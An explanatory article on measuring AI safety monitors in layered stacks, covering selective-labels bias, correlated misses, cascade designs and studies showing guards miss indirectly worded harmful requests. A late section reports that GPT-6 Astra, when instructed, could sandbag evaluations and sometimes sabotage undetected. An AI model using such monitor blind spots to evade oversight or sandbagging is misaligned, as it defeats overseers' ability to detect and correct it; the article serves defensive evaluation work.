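# Measuring what AI safety monitors miss when earlier filters block the evidence

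## What a filter removes from the evidence about later monitors

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use several automated safety checks. One check may read a user's request and block it before it reaches the model. The model itself may refuse. Other software reads the model's answer, or the actions an agent takes, and stops or reports whatever looks dangerous. Developers want to know how often each check misses something harmful, but records of past traffic give them only part of the evidence. When the first check blocked a request, the model never produced an answer, so nobody can look up whether the later checks would have caught it.

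An *upstream filter* is a layer that blocks an input before later layers see it. A *downstream monitor* checks only what earlier layers let through. A layer's *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag, and its *recall* is one minus the miss rate. If a developer computes a downstream monitor's recall from deployment logs, the result covers only the harmful inputs that earlier layers let through, which can be much harder or much easier to detect than harmful inputs in general.

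### The layers and what they record

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the protections against cyber abuse of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026: trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes the system-level classifiers. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers read the model's internal state while it generates and pause the answer if harmful content seems to be coming. In every conversation, a fast topical classifier checks whether the content is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model, the safety reasoner, sorts the content by type of threat and blocks high-risk responses. A separate misalignment monitor reads the model's written reasoning and its actions for signs that an agent is exceeding its instructions. It runs while the agent works,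 and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes, so a flag from this monitor does not always mean that harm was prevented.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar arrangement of trained refusals, classifiers that block requests during the interaction, and retrospective analysis of misuse. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

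The records available in the log depend on where an input stops. An input that a filter blocks leaves its text, the filter's score and the verdict. It leaves no answer, internal activations or output monitor verdict, because these were never produced. If the model refuses, there is an answer to store, but an output monitor that lets the refusal pass has missed nothing, and counting it as a miss would make the monitor look worse than it is. Only an input that the model answers leaves the full set of records. Anthropic's rerouting is an intermediate case, in which the log holds a different model's answer to a blocked request. That answer is weak evidence about what Fable 5 would have written or whether a monitor would have caught it.

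Offline review examines these records later. Anthropic says it keeps prompts and outputs because some attacks show only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping one works. Blocked inputs help reveal such attacks, since a run of blocks is itself a signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that accounts that reach a risk threshold may get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review, with sanctions up to a ban. A ban also keeps whatever the account would have sent next out of the record.

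Storage rules limit how long anyone can go back to a blocked input. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for the prompts and outputs of its most capable models. Under an older policy, *Data input controls and audit*, Anthropic kept flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years and classification scores for seven. Scores kept after the text is deleted are of little help here, since a new monitor needs the text. Some gaps are unrelated to filtering. OpenAI does not apply the misalignment monitor in one of its programming interfaces, and in another it cannot link certain requests into a complete trajectory because they have no lasting conversation identifier.

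### Three rates and a worked example

In a stack with one filter and one monitor, leaving aside the model's own refusals, the filter blocks a share *f* of harmful inputs. The monitor flags a share *a* of the harmful inputs that the filter lets through, and it would flag a share *b* of the blocked ones if it received them.

The monitor's *conditional recall* is *a*. Its *stand-alone recall*, the share of all harmful inputs it would flag if it saw every one, is a weighted average:

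stand-alone recall = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *b*

A developer can estimate the first term by reviewing traffic that passed the filter. Normal operation produces no data on the second term, which concerns blocked inputs. A better filter makes *f* larger, so more of the monitor's stand-alone recall depends on the unobserved term.

The *system miss rate* is the share of all harmful inputs that get past every layer:

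system miss rate = (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*)

This formula does not contain *b*, so while the filter works as it does now, the monitor's behaviour on blocked inputs does not affect how much harm gets through.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter blocks 900 of the harmful inputs and mistakenly blocks 9,000 harmless ones. That leaves 100 harmful inputs among the 990,100 that pass. The monitor flags 40 of those 100. It would also have flagged 855 of the 900 harmful inputs that the filter blocked, but the operator does not know this.

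| Harmful inputs | Number | Monitor flags, or would flag | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the filter | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Blocked by the filter | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 895 | 89.5% |

Even if reviewers have labelled the passed traffic correctly, the log shows 40% recall for a monitor whose stand-alone recall is 89.5%. Both figures are correct, but the first covers only the harmful inputs that passed the filter, while the second covers all harmful inputs. The filter and monitor together miss 60 harmful inputs, a system miss rate of 6%.

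Multiplying the miss rates of two layers tested separately can understate how often the pair misses harmful inputs. Here the filter misses 10% and the monitor, tested alone, misses 10.5%, which gives a product of 1.05%, or 10.5 inputs in 1,000. The pair actually misses 60 in 1,000, nearly six times as many. Multiplying assumes that the layers fail independently, but here the monitor is far more likely to miss a harmful input if the filter also missed it. The true system miss rate exceeds the product by *f* × (1 − *f*) × (*b* − *a*), where *f* is the share of harmful inputs the filter blocks, and *a* and *b* are the monitor's miss rates on blocked and passed harmful inputs. The product is exact only if the monitor does equally well on both groups, or if the filter blocks everything or nothing.

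The correct calculation multiplies the filter's miss rate (10%) by the monitor's miss rate on the inputs the filter missed (60%). Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use the same rule for a somewhat different design, a stack of three checks whose guarantees must all hold. They calculate system safety as a product of conditional probabilities, and the checks' separate rates give only a lower bound on it. In the running example, separate miss rates of 10% and 10.5% are compatible with anything from zero to 100 harmful inputs getting through.

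Real layers seem to miss many of the same cases. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than independence would predict. Figures in the GPT-5.6 card hint at the same pattern within one company's monitor, which caught 74.9% of cybersecurity test cases from the prompt, 79.8% from the generated answer and 80.6% overall. The card does not define "overall", but if it counts cases flagged from either the prompt or the answer, independent misses would have left about 5% uncaught, compared with the actual 19.4%.

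The log can also overstate a monitor's recall. Suppose that, with the same filter, the monitor catches 80 of the 100 harmful inputs that pass but would catch only 450 of the 900 that the filter blocks. Its recall in the log is 80%, but its stand-alone recall is (80 + 450) / 1,000, or 53%. The system misses only 20 inputs, while multiplying the stand-alone miss rates of the filter (10%) and the monitor (47%) gives an estimate of 47.

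This could happen if a team trains its monitor only on traffic that passes the filter. If the filter blocks most bluntly worded requests, the blunt ones that get through are mostly harmless, perhaps fiction or news, and the monitor may learn to ignore blunt wording. It would then be good at catching disguised harmful requests but poor at catching blunt ones, because the filter kept those out of its training data. That is reasonable while the filter is in place, but dangerous if somebody treats the 80% as a reason to relax it.

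An operator cannot tell from the log alone which of these worlds they are in. If *a* = 40% on the passed traffic and the filter blocks *f* = 90% of harmful inputs, the monitor's stand-alone recall could be as low as 4%, if it would flag none of the blocked inputs, or as high as 94%, if it would flag all of them. More traffic of the same kind will not narrow that range, because its width is *f*.

### Selective labels

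Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision allowed to proceed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term using the example of bail, where courts learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released them. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because the judge chose whom to release, partly for reasons that no dataset records.

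The same structure appears wherever somebody screens people or things before the outcome is known. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes these decisions as censoring the outcomes that analysts want to predict. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found instances in child welfare assessment, hiring, credit, wildlife conservation and social media content moderation. Content moderation is the most similar to the AI case.

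A model's performance on selected cases can be a poor guide to its performance on the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models predicted which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Among catheterised patients, they scored 0.740 to 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days, which is worse than guessing. Part of the drop may come from the change of outcome, since untested patients have no catheterisation result to predict. But the paper also derives a mechanism that can cause a drop even when the outcome stays the same. A patient whose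 electrocardiogram looks normal gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor. Normal-looking traces therefore go with disease surprisingly often among tested patients, and a model trained on them learns a relationship that fails, or even reverses, in everyone else. In the paper's simulations, the effect grew as testing became more selective.

AI filtering differs from bail and medicine in a helpful way, because the company still has the request it blocked, at least until its retention period ends. Reviewers can read the request and decide whether it was harmful, and some monitors can score it afterward. A bank that rejects a loan applicant, by contrast, can never observe whether that person would have repaid. The AI company still can't observe what would have happened next if it hadn't blocked the request.

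### Which questions need the blocked inputs

A developer can still measure quite a lot without examining blocked inputs. To estimate how many harmful inputs got through, 60 in the example, the developer can draw a random sample of inputs that passed the filter and that the monitor did not flag, have people label them, and scale up the harmful count. The sample must be large because only about one in 16,500 of these inputs is harmful.

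Converting that count into a system miss rate requires the total number of harmful inputs, most of which were blocked. Estimating that total means reading some blocked inputs, but not releasing any. There are few blocked inputs, and about one in eleven is harmful, so a modest random sample is enough for a useful estimate. Treating every blocked input as harmful would be a serious mistake. In the example, it would make the denominator 10,000 instead of 1,000 and the system miss rate 0.6% instead of 6%. Filters block many harmless requests by design. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on requests that it knows are likely benign, a "safety margin" larger than in any of its earlier launches. Widening such a margin blocks more harmless inputs, so a miss rate computed from raw block counts falls even if the filter catches no more harmful inputs.

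The next quantity is the unknown *b*, the monitor's performance on the blocked inputs. If the monitor reads only the input, a developer can run it over the stored text and compare its verdicts with the reviewers' labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls a decision system backtestable when analysts can apply it retrospectively to cases already decided. Software that reads stored text is backtestable, but a human loan officer is not, because nobody can find out what the officer would have decided about the same applicant in another setting.

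A monitor that reads outputs or actions is harder to test on blocked inputs. The software can be rerun, but a blocked input has no output for it to read. Some of the strongest current designs are of this kind. The exchange classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), built at Anthropic, judge each part of an answer in light of the request that led to it. This is partly to stop attackers who scatter fragments of a harmful question through an innocent-looking document, which often becomes detectable only when the model begins to reassemble them. Activation classifiers need the model's internal state, and OpenAI's misalignment monitor needs a record of reasoning and actions. To learn how any of these would treat a blocked input, developers have to let the model process it, either live (for instance by letting a random share of blocked inputs through)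 or in an offline re-run that reaches no user.

The same need arises when the question is about a different filter. D'Amour gives an example from his work for a company that made very small loans. The company's data showed whether borrowers approved by human officers had repaid. If a proposed AI system would have refused one of these borrowers, he could check whether that borrower had defaulted. If the AI would have accepted an applicant whom the officers refused, there was no loan and so no repayment to look up. The range of possible answers when comparing the officers with the untried AI therefore grows with the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the AI would have accepted.

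In an AI stack, therefore, passed traffic can show what a stricter filter would have stopped and how much of that was harmless, but not what a looser filter would let through to the later layers. The extreme case is a filter that fails or that the company removes. In the first version of the running example, all 1,000 harmful inputs would then reach the monitor, and it would miss 105 of them. An operator who applied the logged 60% miss rate to all 1,000 would expect 600 misses, and might keep an expensive filter longer than is justified. In the reverse version, an operator relying on the log would expect 200 misses, when the true number is 470. Even these figures assume that users keep sending the same inputs. People who discover that a filter is gone may send more harmful requests and phrase them differently, so knowing *b* for past blocked inputs does not establish how well the monitor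 would handle new ones.

### Screens that clear instead of block

The first layer in the examples so far blocks inputs it flags as suspicious. Many stacks also contain a first stage that clears inputs that look harmless, so that a slower and more expensive second stage examines only the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues describe such a cascade around Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe, a classifier that needs very little extra computation because it reuses computations the model has already made, scores every exchange as the model generates it. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system decides using a weighted combination of the two scores. In a month of production traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the larger classifier never examined the other 94.5%. This design saves computation, and it works because the first stage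 can tolerate false alarms. Flagged exchanges are "escalated rather than refused", so a mistaken flag uses a little computing time but does not annoy a user. In the GPT-6 Astra stack, the topical classifier in front of the safety reasoner plays the same role.

A clearing screen also produces selective labels, but it hides the inputs that look safe instead of the suspicious ones. Suppose the filter in the running example now escalates its 9,900 suspicious inputs to the monitor instead of blocking them, and clears the remaining 990,100. The monitor flags 855 of the 900 harmful inputs it receives, so its recall in the log is 95%, up from 40% in the earlier arrangement. Its stand-alone recall is still 89.5%. But the system now misses 145 harmful inputs, because the monitor passes 45 and the filter clears 100. The monitor would have flagged 40 of those 100 if it had received them.

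| The same two classifiers | First stage blocks | First stage clears |
|---|---|---|
| An input is stopped if | either one flags it | both flag it |
| Monitor's recall in the log | 40% | 95% |
| Monitor's stand-alone recall | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Harmful inputs missed, of 1,000 | 60 | 145 |

A second stage can therefore never catch harmful exchanges that the first stage has cleared, and high recall in the second stage's own log doesn't measure those misses. This makes the evidence for the first stage important. For an earlier version of their cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming (attacks by people hired to break the system). That is reasonable evidence about attacks similar to the ones the testers tried, but other kinds of harmful exchanges could remain undetected in the cleared traffic.

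A developer can fill the gap by running the expensive second stage on a random sample of cleared exchanges. These exchanges ran to completion, so their outputs already exist and checking them exposes no one to anything new. But few of them are harmful, so a sample will contain few useful cases. In the rewired example, about one cleared input in 9,900 is harmful, compared with one in eleven blocked inputs.

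Human review is often the last clearing screen. Anthropic allows its staff to read retained conversations only through a controlled path, for example after an automated system has flagged the content. This rule protects privacy, but it also means that a conversation no layer flagged will usually have no human label. If people read only flagged traffic, the operator in the running example cannot even compute the 40%, because they know about the 40 harmful inputs the monitor flagged but not the 60 it missed.

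## Laboratory tests of monitors alone and in layers

In a laboratory test, the tester sends every harmful input to every layer, including inputs that a filter would normally block. The tester then has each layer's verdict on each input, and can count how many the filter flags, how many the monitor flags and how many both miss. The tester can also calculate the monitor's recall on inputs the filter blocks, which deployment logs never show.

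### Seven monitors on the same 647 requests

Karne tested monitors this way on 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model wrote extra versions of each request to cover three levels of explicitness. Indirect wording only implies the aim, direct wording states it plainly, and blunt wording states it without softening. Two people checked 100 of these sets. One found the intent unchanged in 97 sets and the other in all 100, though they often ranked the direct version as blunter than the blunt one.

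Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the requests in indirect wording, 71 in direct wording and 12 in blunt wording. It refused 344 requests every time in blunt wording but answered a softer version. For 297 of those 344, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful as a reply to the original request, so Gemma was not merely answering a milder question.

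Seven monitors scored the same texts. Four were text guards, which are language models that classify requests as safe or unsafe. Two were probes on Gemma's internal activations, and the last, Latent Guard, compares those activations with averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. All seven used only the request as input, so they could score it whether or not Gemma refused.

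If Gemma's refusals count as one layer and a monitor as the other, the monitor's stand-alone recall is its recall on all 647 requests, and its conditional recall is its recall on the requests Gemma answers. A guard usually runs before the model, but the order doesn't change which requests get past both. The first three columns of figures below are for indirect wording.

| Monitor | Recall, all 647 | Recall, 307 refused | Recall, 340 answered | Missed, of 344 flipped |
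|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |

Every monitor caught requests that Gemma refused more often than requests it answered, even for direct and blunt wording. The attention probe was the best of the seven on requests Gemma would have refused anyway. Its stand-alone recall is higher than Qwen3Guard's, but its conditional recall is lower, so a developer who compared them by stand-alone recall, the usual benchmark figure, would pick the one that adds less to Gemma's own refusals. Multiplying separate miss rates also gives the wrong total. Gemma answers 53% of the indirect requests and the attention probe misses 55% of them,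 so multiplying gives an estimate of 29% getting past both, but the actual share is 41%.

Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four text guards taken together caught requests that Gemma refused more often than those it answered, although four of the 32 combinations of guard and category went the other way. This makes it less likely that the gap arises mainly because Gemma answers the milder requests and the guards flag the more severe ones, with wording playing little part. Even with thresholds loosened to let them flag up to 10% of ordinary prompts, the text guards caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average.

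An experiment on Qwen3Guard's activations supports the view that wording causes the guard to miss requests. Karne measured the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect versions of a request, then added half of that difference while the guard read an indirect request. The guard's flag rate on answered requests rose from 26% to 91%, even though the text stayed the same. With a random change of the same size, the rate was 28%. Karne also fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness. This raised its recall on answered indirect requests that it had not seen in training from 24% to 89%, but it also raised the false alarm rate on harmless questions that contain a violent-sounding word from 0.4% to 9.4%.

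Conditional recall depends on the model as well as the monitor. When Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, the model answered 482 of the indirect requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard's recall was about the same on refused and answered requests. A developer who changes the underlying model therefore needs to measure the monitor's conditional recall again.

### Why layers miss the same cases

Software engineers studied a similar problem in the 1980s. Some safety-critical systems ran several programs that separate teams had written from the same specification, in the hope that the programs would not all fail on the same input. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that separate teams are not enough, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*. If two teams work independently, both programs fail on *x* with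 probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, both programs fail together at a higher rate than the product of their individual failure rates, even if the teams never communicate.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other, so each method has its own θ:

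P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if each tends to do well where the other does poorly, and the pair then fails less often than it would if the two failed independently.

Suppose half of all harmful inputs are blunt and half are disguised. Monitor A misses 10% of the blunt ones and 50% of the disguised ones, or 30% overall. An operator can pair it with one of three other monitors, each of which also misses 30% overall.

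| Second monitor | Misses, blunt | Misses, disguised | Product of miss rates | Covariance | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as A | 10% | 50% | 9% | +4% | 13% |
| Equally good on both | 30% | 30% | 9% | 0 | 9% |
| Opposite weakness | 50% | 10% | 9% | −4% | 5% |

The three candidates look identical when tested alone. The covariance was 4.95 percentage points in the running example from the previous section, where the product was 1.05% and the system miss rate was 6%.

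With each monitor set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, Karne's best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 flipped requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair together flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116 when Karne loosened it to the same rate. When Karne held the pair to 1%, it missed 163, more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging the two monitors' rankings, instead of flagging whenever either one did, reduced the misses to 133, but no other pair beat the best single monitor that way.

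Karne attributes the poor results of stacking to shared blind spots, but the limit on false alarms also contributes. Two monitors that each flag 1% of ordinary prompts can flag nearly 2% between them, so keeping the pair to 1% requires stricter thresholds for both, and each monitor then catches less. Even if the misses of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had been independent, the pair would have missed 149 requests at the 1% limit, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

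The pattern across the 21 pairs fits Littlewood and Miller's model. The two probes and Latent Guard all read Gemma's activations and were trained on the same dataset, and each pair among them missed 14 or 15 more requests together than independence predicts. gpt-oss-safeguard reasons through a written policy before giving a verdict, and its joint misses with every monitor except WildGuard were within three requests of that prediction. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the margin of error on each pair's count is roughly 15 requests either way. gpt-oss-safeguard also changed its verdict on 17% to 25% of requests from one run to the next, and random verdicts make misses look independent without making a monitor more useful.

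Karne calculated these joint misses only for the flipped requests, most of which are hard for every monitor. Leaving out the easy requests removes much of the variation in difficulty that causes the Eckhardt–Lee effect. The monitors' misses would probably coincide more over a realistic mix of easy and hard requests than these figures suggest.

### Conditional rates and worst cases

Multiplying conditional rates, as the previous section did for a filter and a monitor, is an application of the chain rule of probability. For the three checks that Bensalem and colleagues propose, on the user's instructions (U), the operating environment (O) and the physical action (F), it gives:

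P(safe) = *p*_U × *p*_O|U × *p*_F|O,U

Here *p*_O|U is the probability that the second guarantee holds, given that the first one does. If a developer knows only the three separate probabilities, the chance that all three guarantees hold could be as low as:

P(safe) ≥ max(0, *p*_U + *p*_O + *p*_F − 2)

Three guarantees that each hold 95% of the time therefore all hold together at least 85% of the time. If they were independent, the figure would be 85.7%, so assuming independence makes little difference in this design.

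It makes a large difference in a stack of filters, where a harmful input gets through only if every layer misses it. The chain rule then applies to misses:

system miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂|₁ × *m*₃|₁,₂

The term *m*₂|₁ is the second layer's miss rate on inputs that the first layer missed. If only the layers' separate miss rates are known, the combined miss rate could be as high as the smallest of them, because the other layers might catch nothing that the best layer misses. Layers that miss 20%, 10% and 5% on their own would together miss 0.1% if they failed independently, but could miss as much as 5%, which is fifty times as much.

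Shared failures also have opposite effects in the two designs. For given separate failure rates, they make the three-check agent safer than independence implies, because the failures are concentrated in fewer cases. Bensalem and colleagues therefore treat independence as a pessimistic assumption. The same assumption is optimistic for a filter stack, which shared failures make less safe than independence implies.

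Conditional rates go out of date easily. Bensalem and colleagues note that a developer who replaces the underlying language model has to estimate all the probabilities again from new records. In a filter stack, retraining the first layer changes which inputs reach the second, so the second layer's conditional miss rate can change even if the second layer itself stays the same.

### How developers score their cascades

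Cunningham and colleagues ran two kinds of test on Anthropic's classifier cascades. In one, people attacked each complete system, trying to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

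| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

This test measures the whole system against people who can learn from their failures, but the counts are small. The 95% confidence interval for one vulnerability in 198,000 queries runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rate for the oldest system. The four systems did not all protect the same model, and the reward scheme and the questions changed partway through. Results also depend on who attacks. Experts outside the reward programme found attacks on the cascade of two language models that worked on all the target questions, though this took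 a lot of effort and automated tools. The figures are rates per query, including failed experiments, so they are not miss rates and cannot show which layer stopped an attack.

The other test compares layers. Cunningham and colleagues ran each classifier over about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, with every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary prompts. They used only exchanges from attackers whose work had never been used as training data. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching the larger of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining the two external classifiers. The probe's ranking of the attacks also resembled the larger classifier's ranking less than the smaller classifier's did, as one would expect from Littlewood and Miller's model. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on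 the test exchanges, which inflates the combined scores somewhat, though equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The cascade clears prompts that a probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those scored above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a language model for a verdict. In live use, the language model would not receive the clearest attacks or the most harmless-looking prompts, but in the laboratory both classifiers scored every prompt. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlap.

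The error in that comparison is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This is a sensible way to choose a product, but it doesn't show the miss rates. Flash has a weighted error of 2.04% and misses 8.58% of short attack prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected has a weighted error of 2.64% and also misses 8.58%. Flagging a prompt whenever either one does would still miss 8.58% if both miss the same prompts, but only 0.7% if their misses are independent. Their separate scores don't show how much their misses overlap.

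One of the nine test sets comes close to measuring conditional recall. Its prompts are attacks rewritten as stories, and the researchers used an automated grader to check that the model's responses were harmful. On this set, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. As in Karne's study, the classifiers did worse on requests the model would answer, though here rewriting the attacks as stories may account for much of the difference.

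### What companies report about their layers

OpenAI's system cards report separate tests of the model and of the safeguards around it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, with the production safeguards off, and states that they measure only one layer. It took the same approach for GPT-5.6. The recall figures for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity monitor, mentioned in the previous section, cover a prepared set of test cases. None of these numbers is the second term in the chain rule, a classifier's recall on jailbreaks that have already worked on the model. The jailbreak tests produce exactly those cases, so OpenAI could measure this recall with little extra work by running the production classifiers over the successful attacks.

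The choice of test prompts also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI used attack programs to write the fixed jailbreak prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly on them. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack program that was not used in training. Another OpenAI test set consists of difficult conversations from real use that earlier models handled poorly, and OpenAI warns that error rates on it do not represent average traffic.

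For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also tried a more representative method. It took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and graded those replies automatically. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating the older GPT-5.5, the predicted rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. The method uses a realistic mix of conversations, but it forecasts only the model's own output, before any later layer acts on it.

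Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned behaviour by the company's own models, including during internal use. Anthropic evaluates its offline monitoring and separately describes blocking measures such as sandboxes and blocking classifiers. It rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely" to be. The weaker claim makes sense under the chain rule, because a model whose misalignment had escaped Anthropic's assessments would probably also be harder than average for the company's monitors to catch.

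The research organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They call their review "relatively lightweight"; they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

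### The mix of traffic and users who adapt

A score on a prepared set depends on the proportions of easy and hard cases in it. Karne reports that Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of the requests in indirect wording and 99% in blunt wording. Its stand-alone recall would be 93% if a tenth of harmful traffic were indirect and the rest blunt, but 46% if those proportions were reversed. Only 14 of the 647 requests were indirect in the benchmarks' original wording, so a test on the published versions would include very little of the wording that monitors miss most often.

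Upstream filters can also remove material from test sets. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67. The rewriting model had refused 29 of those, mostly about biology. The final set therefore contains less of the material that AI developers worry about most.

The choice of harmless prompts also affects the results, because it determines the thresholds. With thresholds that flagged 1% of prompts from one collection of chatbot conversations, the seven monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from another. When Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the second collection, WildGuard missed 258 of the flipped requests, up from 177. A company whose users resemble the second group would have to accept either more false alarms or a much higher miss rate than the original test suggested.

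Prepared sets usually count each request once, but a user whose request is blocked can try again. Gemma answered 1.9% of Karne's requests in blunt wording, but 55% in at least one of the three versions. OpenAI's multi-turn test for GPT-6 Astra partly accounts for repeated attempts. An automated attacker adjusts its approach after each reply, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any allowed attempt. Scores on fixed prompts may be a poor guide to performance against such attackers. Kramár and colleagues, whose best classifiers did well on several fixed sets, report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

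An AI agent can also adapt to a monitor that watches it for misbehaviour. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors and found that it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These experiments do not measure how often Astra would try to evade monitors in ordinary use. OpenAI also cautions that its alignment tests are less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested.

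## What deployment logs can show by themselves

A deployment log captures the real mix of traffic, which laboratory tests lack, but it has no monitor verdicts on the inputs that the filter blocked. An analyst can fill this gap by assuming that blocked and passed inputs are alike in some stated way. Without this assumption, the analyst can still calculate the full range of answers consistent with the log, but that range is very wide if the filter is strong.

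### Reweighting the cases that passed

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar gap for decades. Hospitals scan many people for cancer but take biopsies mainly from those with abnormal scans, so they rarely find the cancers that scans miss. Statisticians call this distortion *verification bias*. Begg and Greenes (1983) showed how to correct for it by assuming that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to have cancer as those who did not.

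Under that assumption, the cancer rate among biopsied patients with abnormal scans applies to everyone with an abnormal scan, and the same goes for normal scans. Bayes' rule then gives the scan's sensitivity, which is the medical term for recall:

sensitivity = P(abnormal) × P(cancer | abnormal) / [P(abnormal) × P(cancer | abnormal) + P(normal) × P(cancer | normal)]

The shares of abnormal and normal scans come from all patients, and the two cancer rates come from those who were biopsied. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through an example with 500 patients.

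| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The corrected estimate is 66.7 of 116.7 cancers, or 57%. The correction also raises specificity, the share of healthy patients with a normal scan, from 58% to 91%. Changes in real studies can be smaller. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the correction lowered the sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer from 97% to 86%.

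The same calculation can be done by *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts each sampled case as one divided by its chance of being sampled. Doctors biopsied one in ten patients with normal scans, so each of the five cancers they found in those patients counts as ten.

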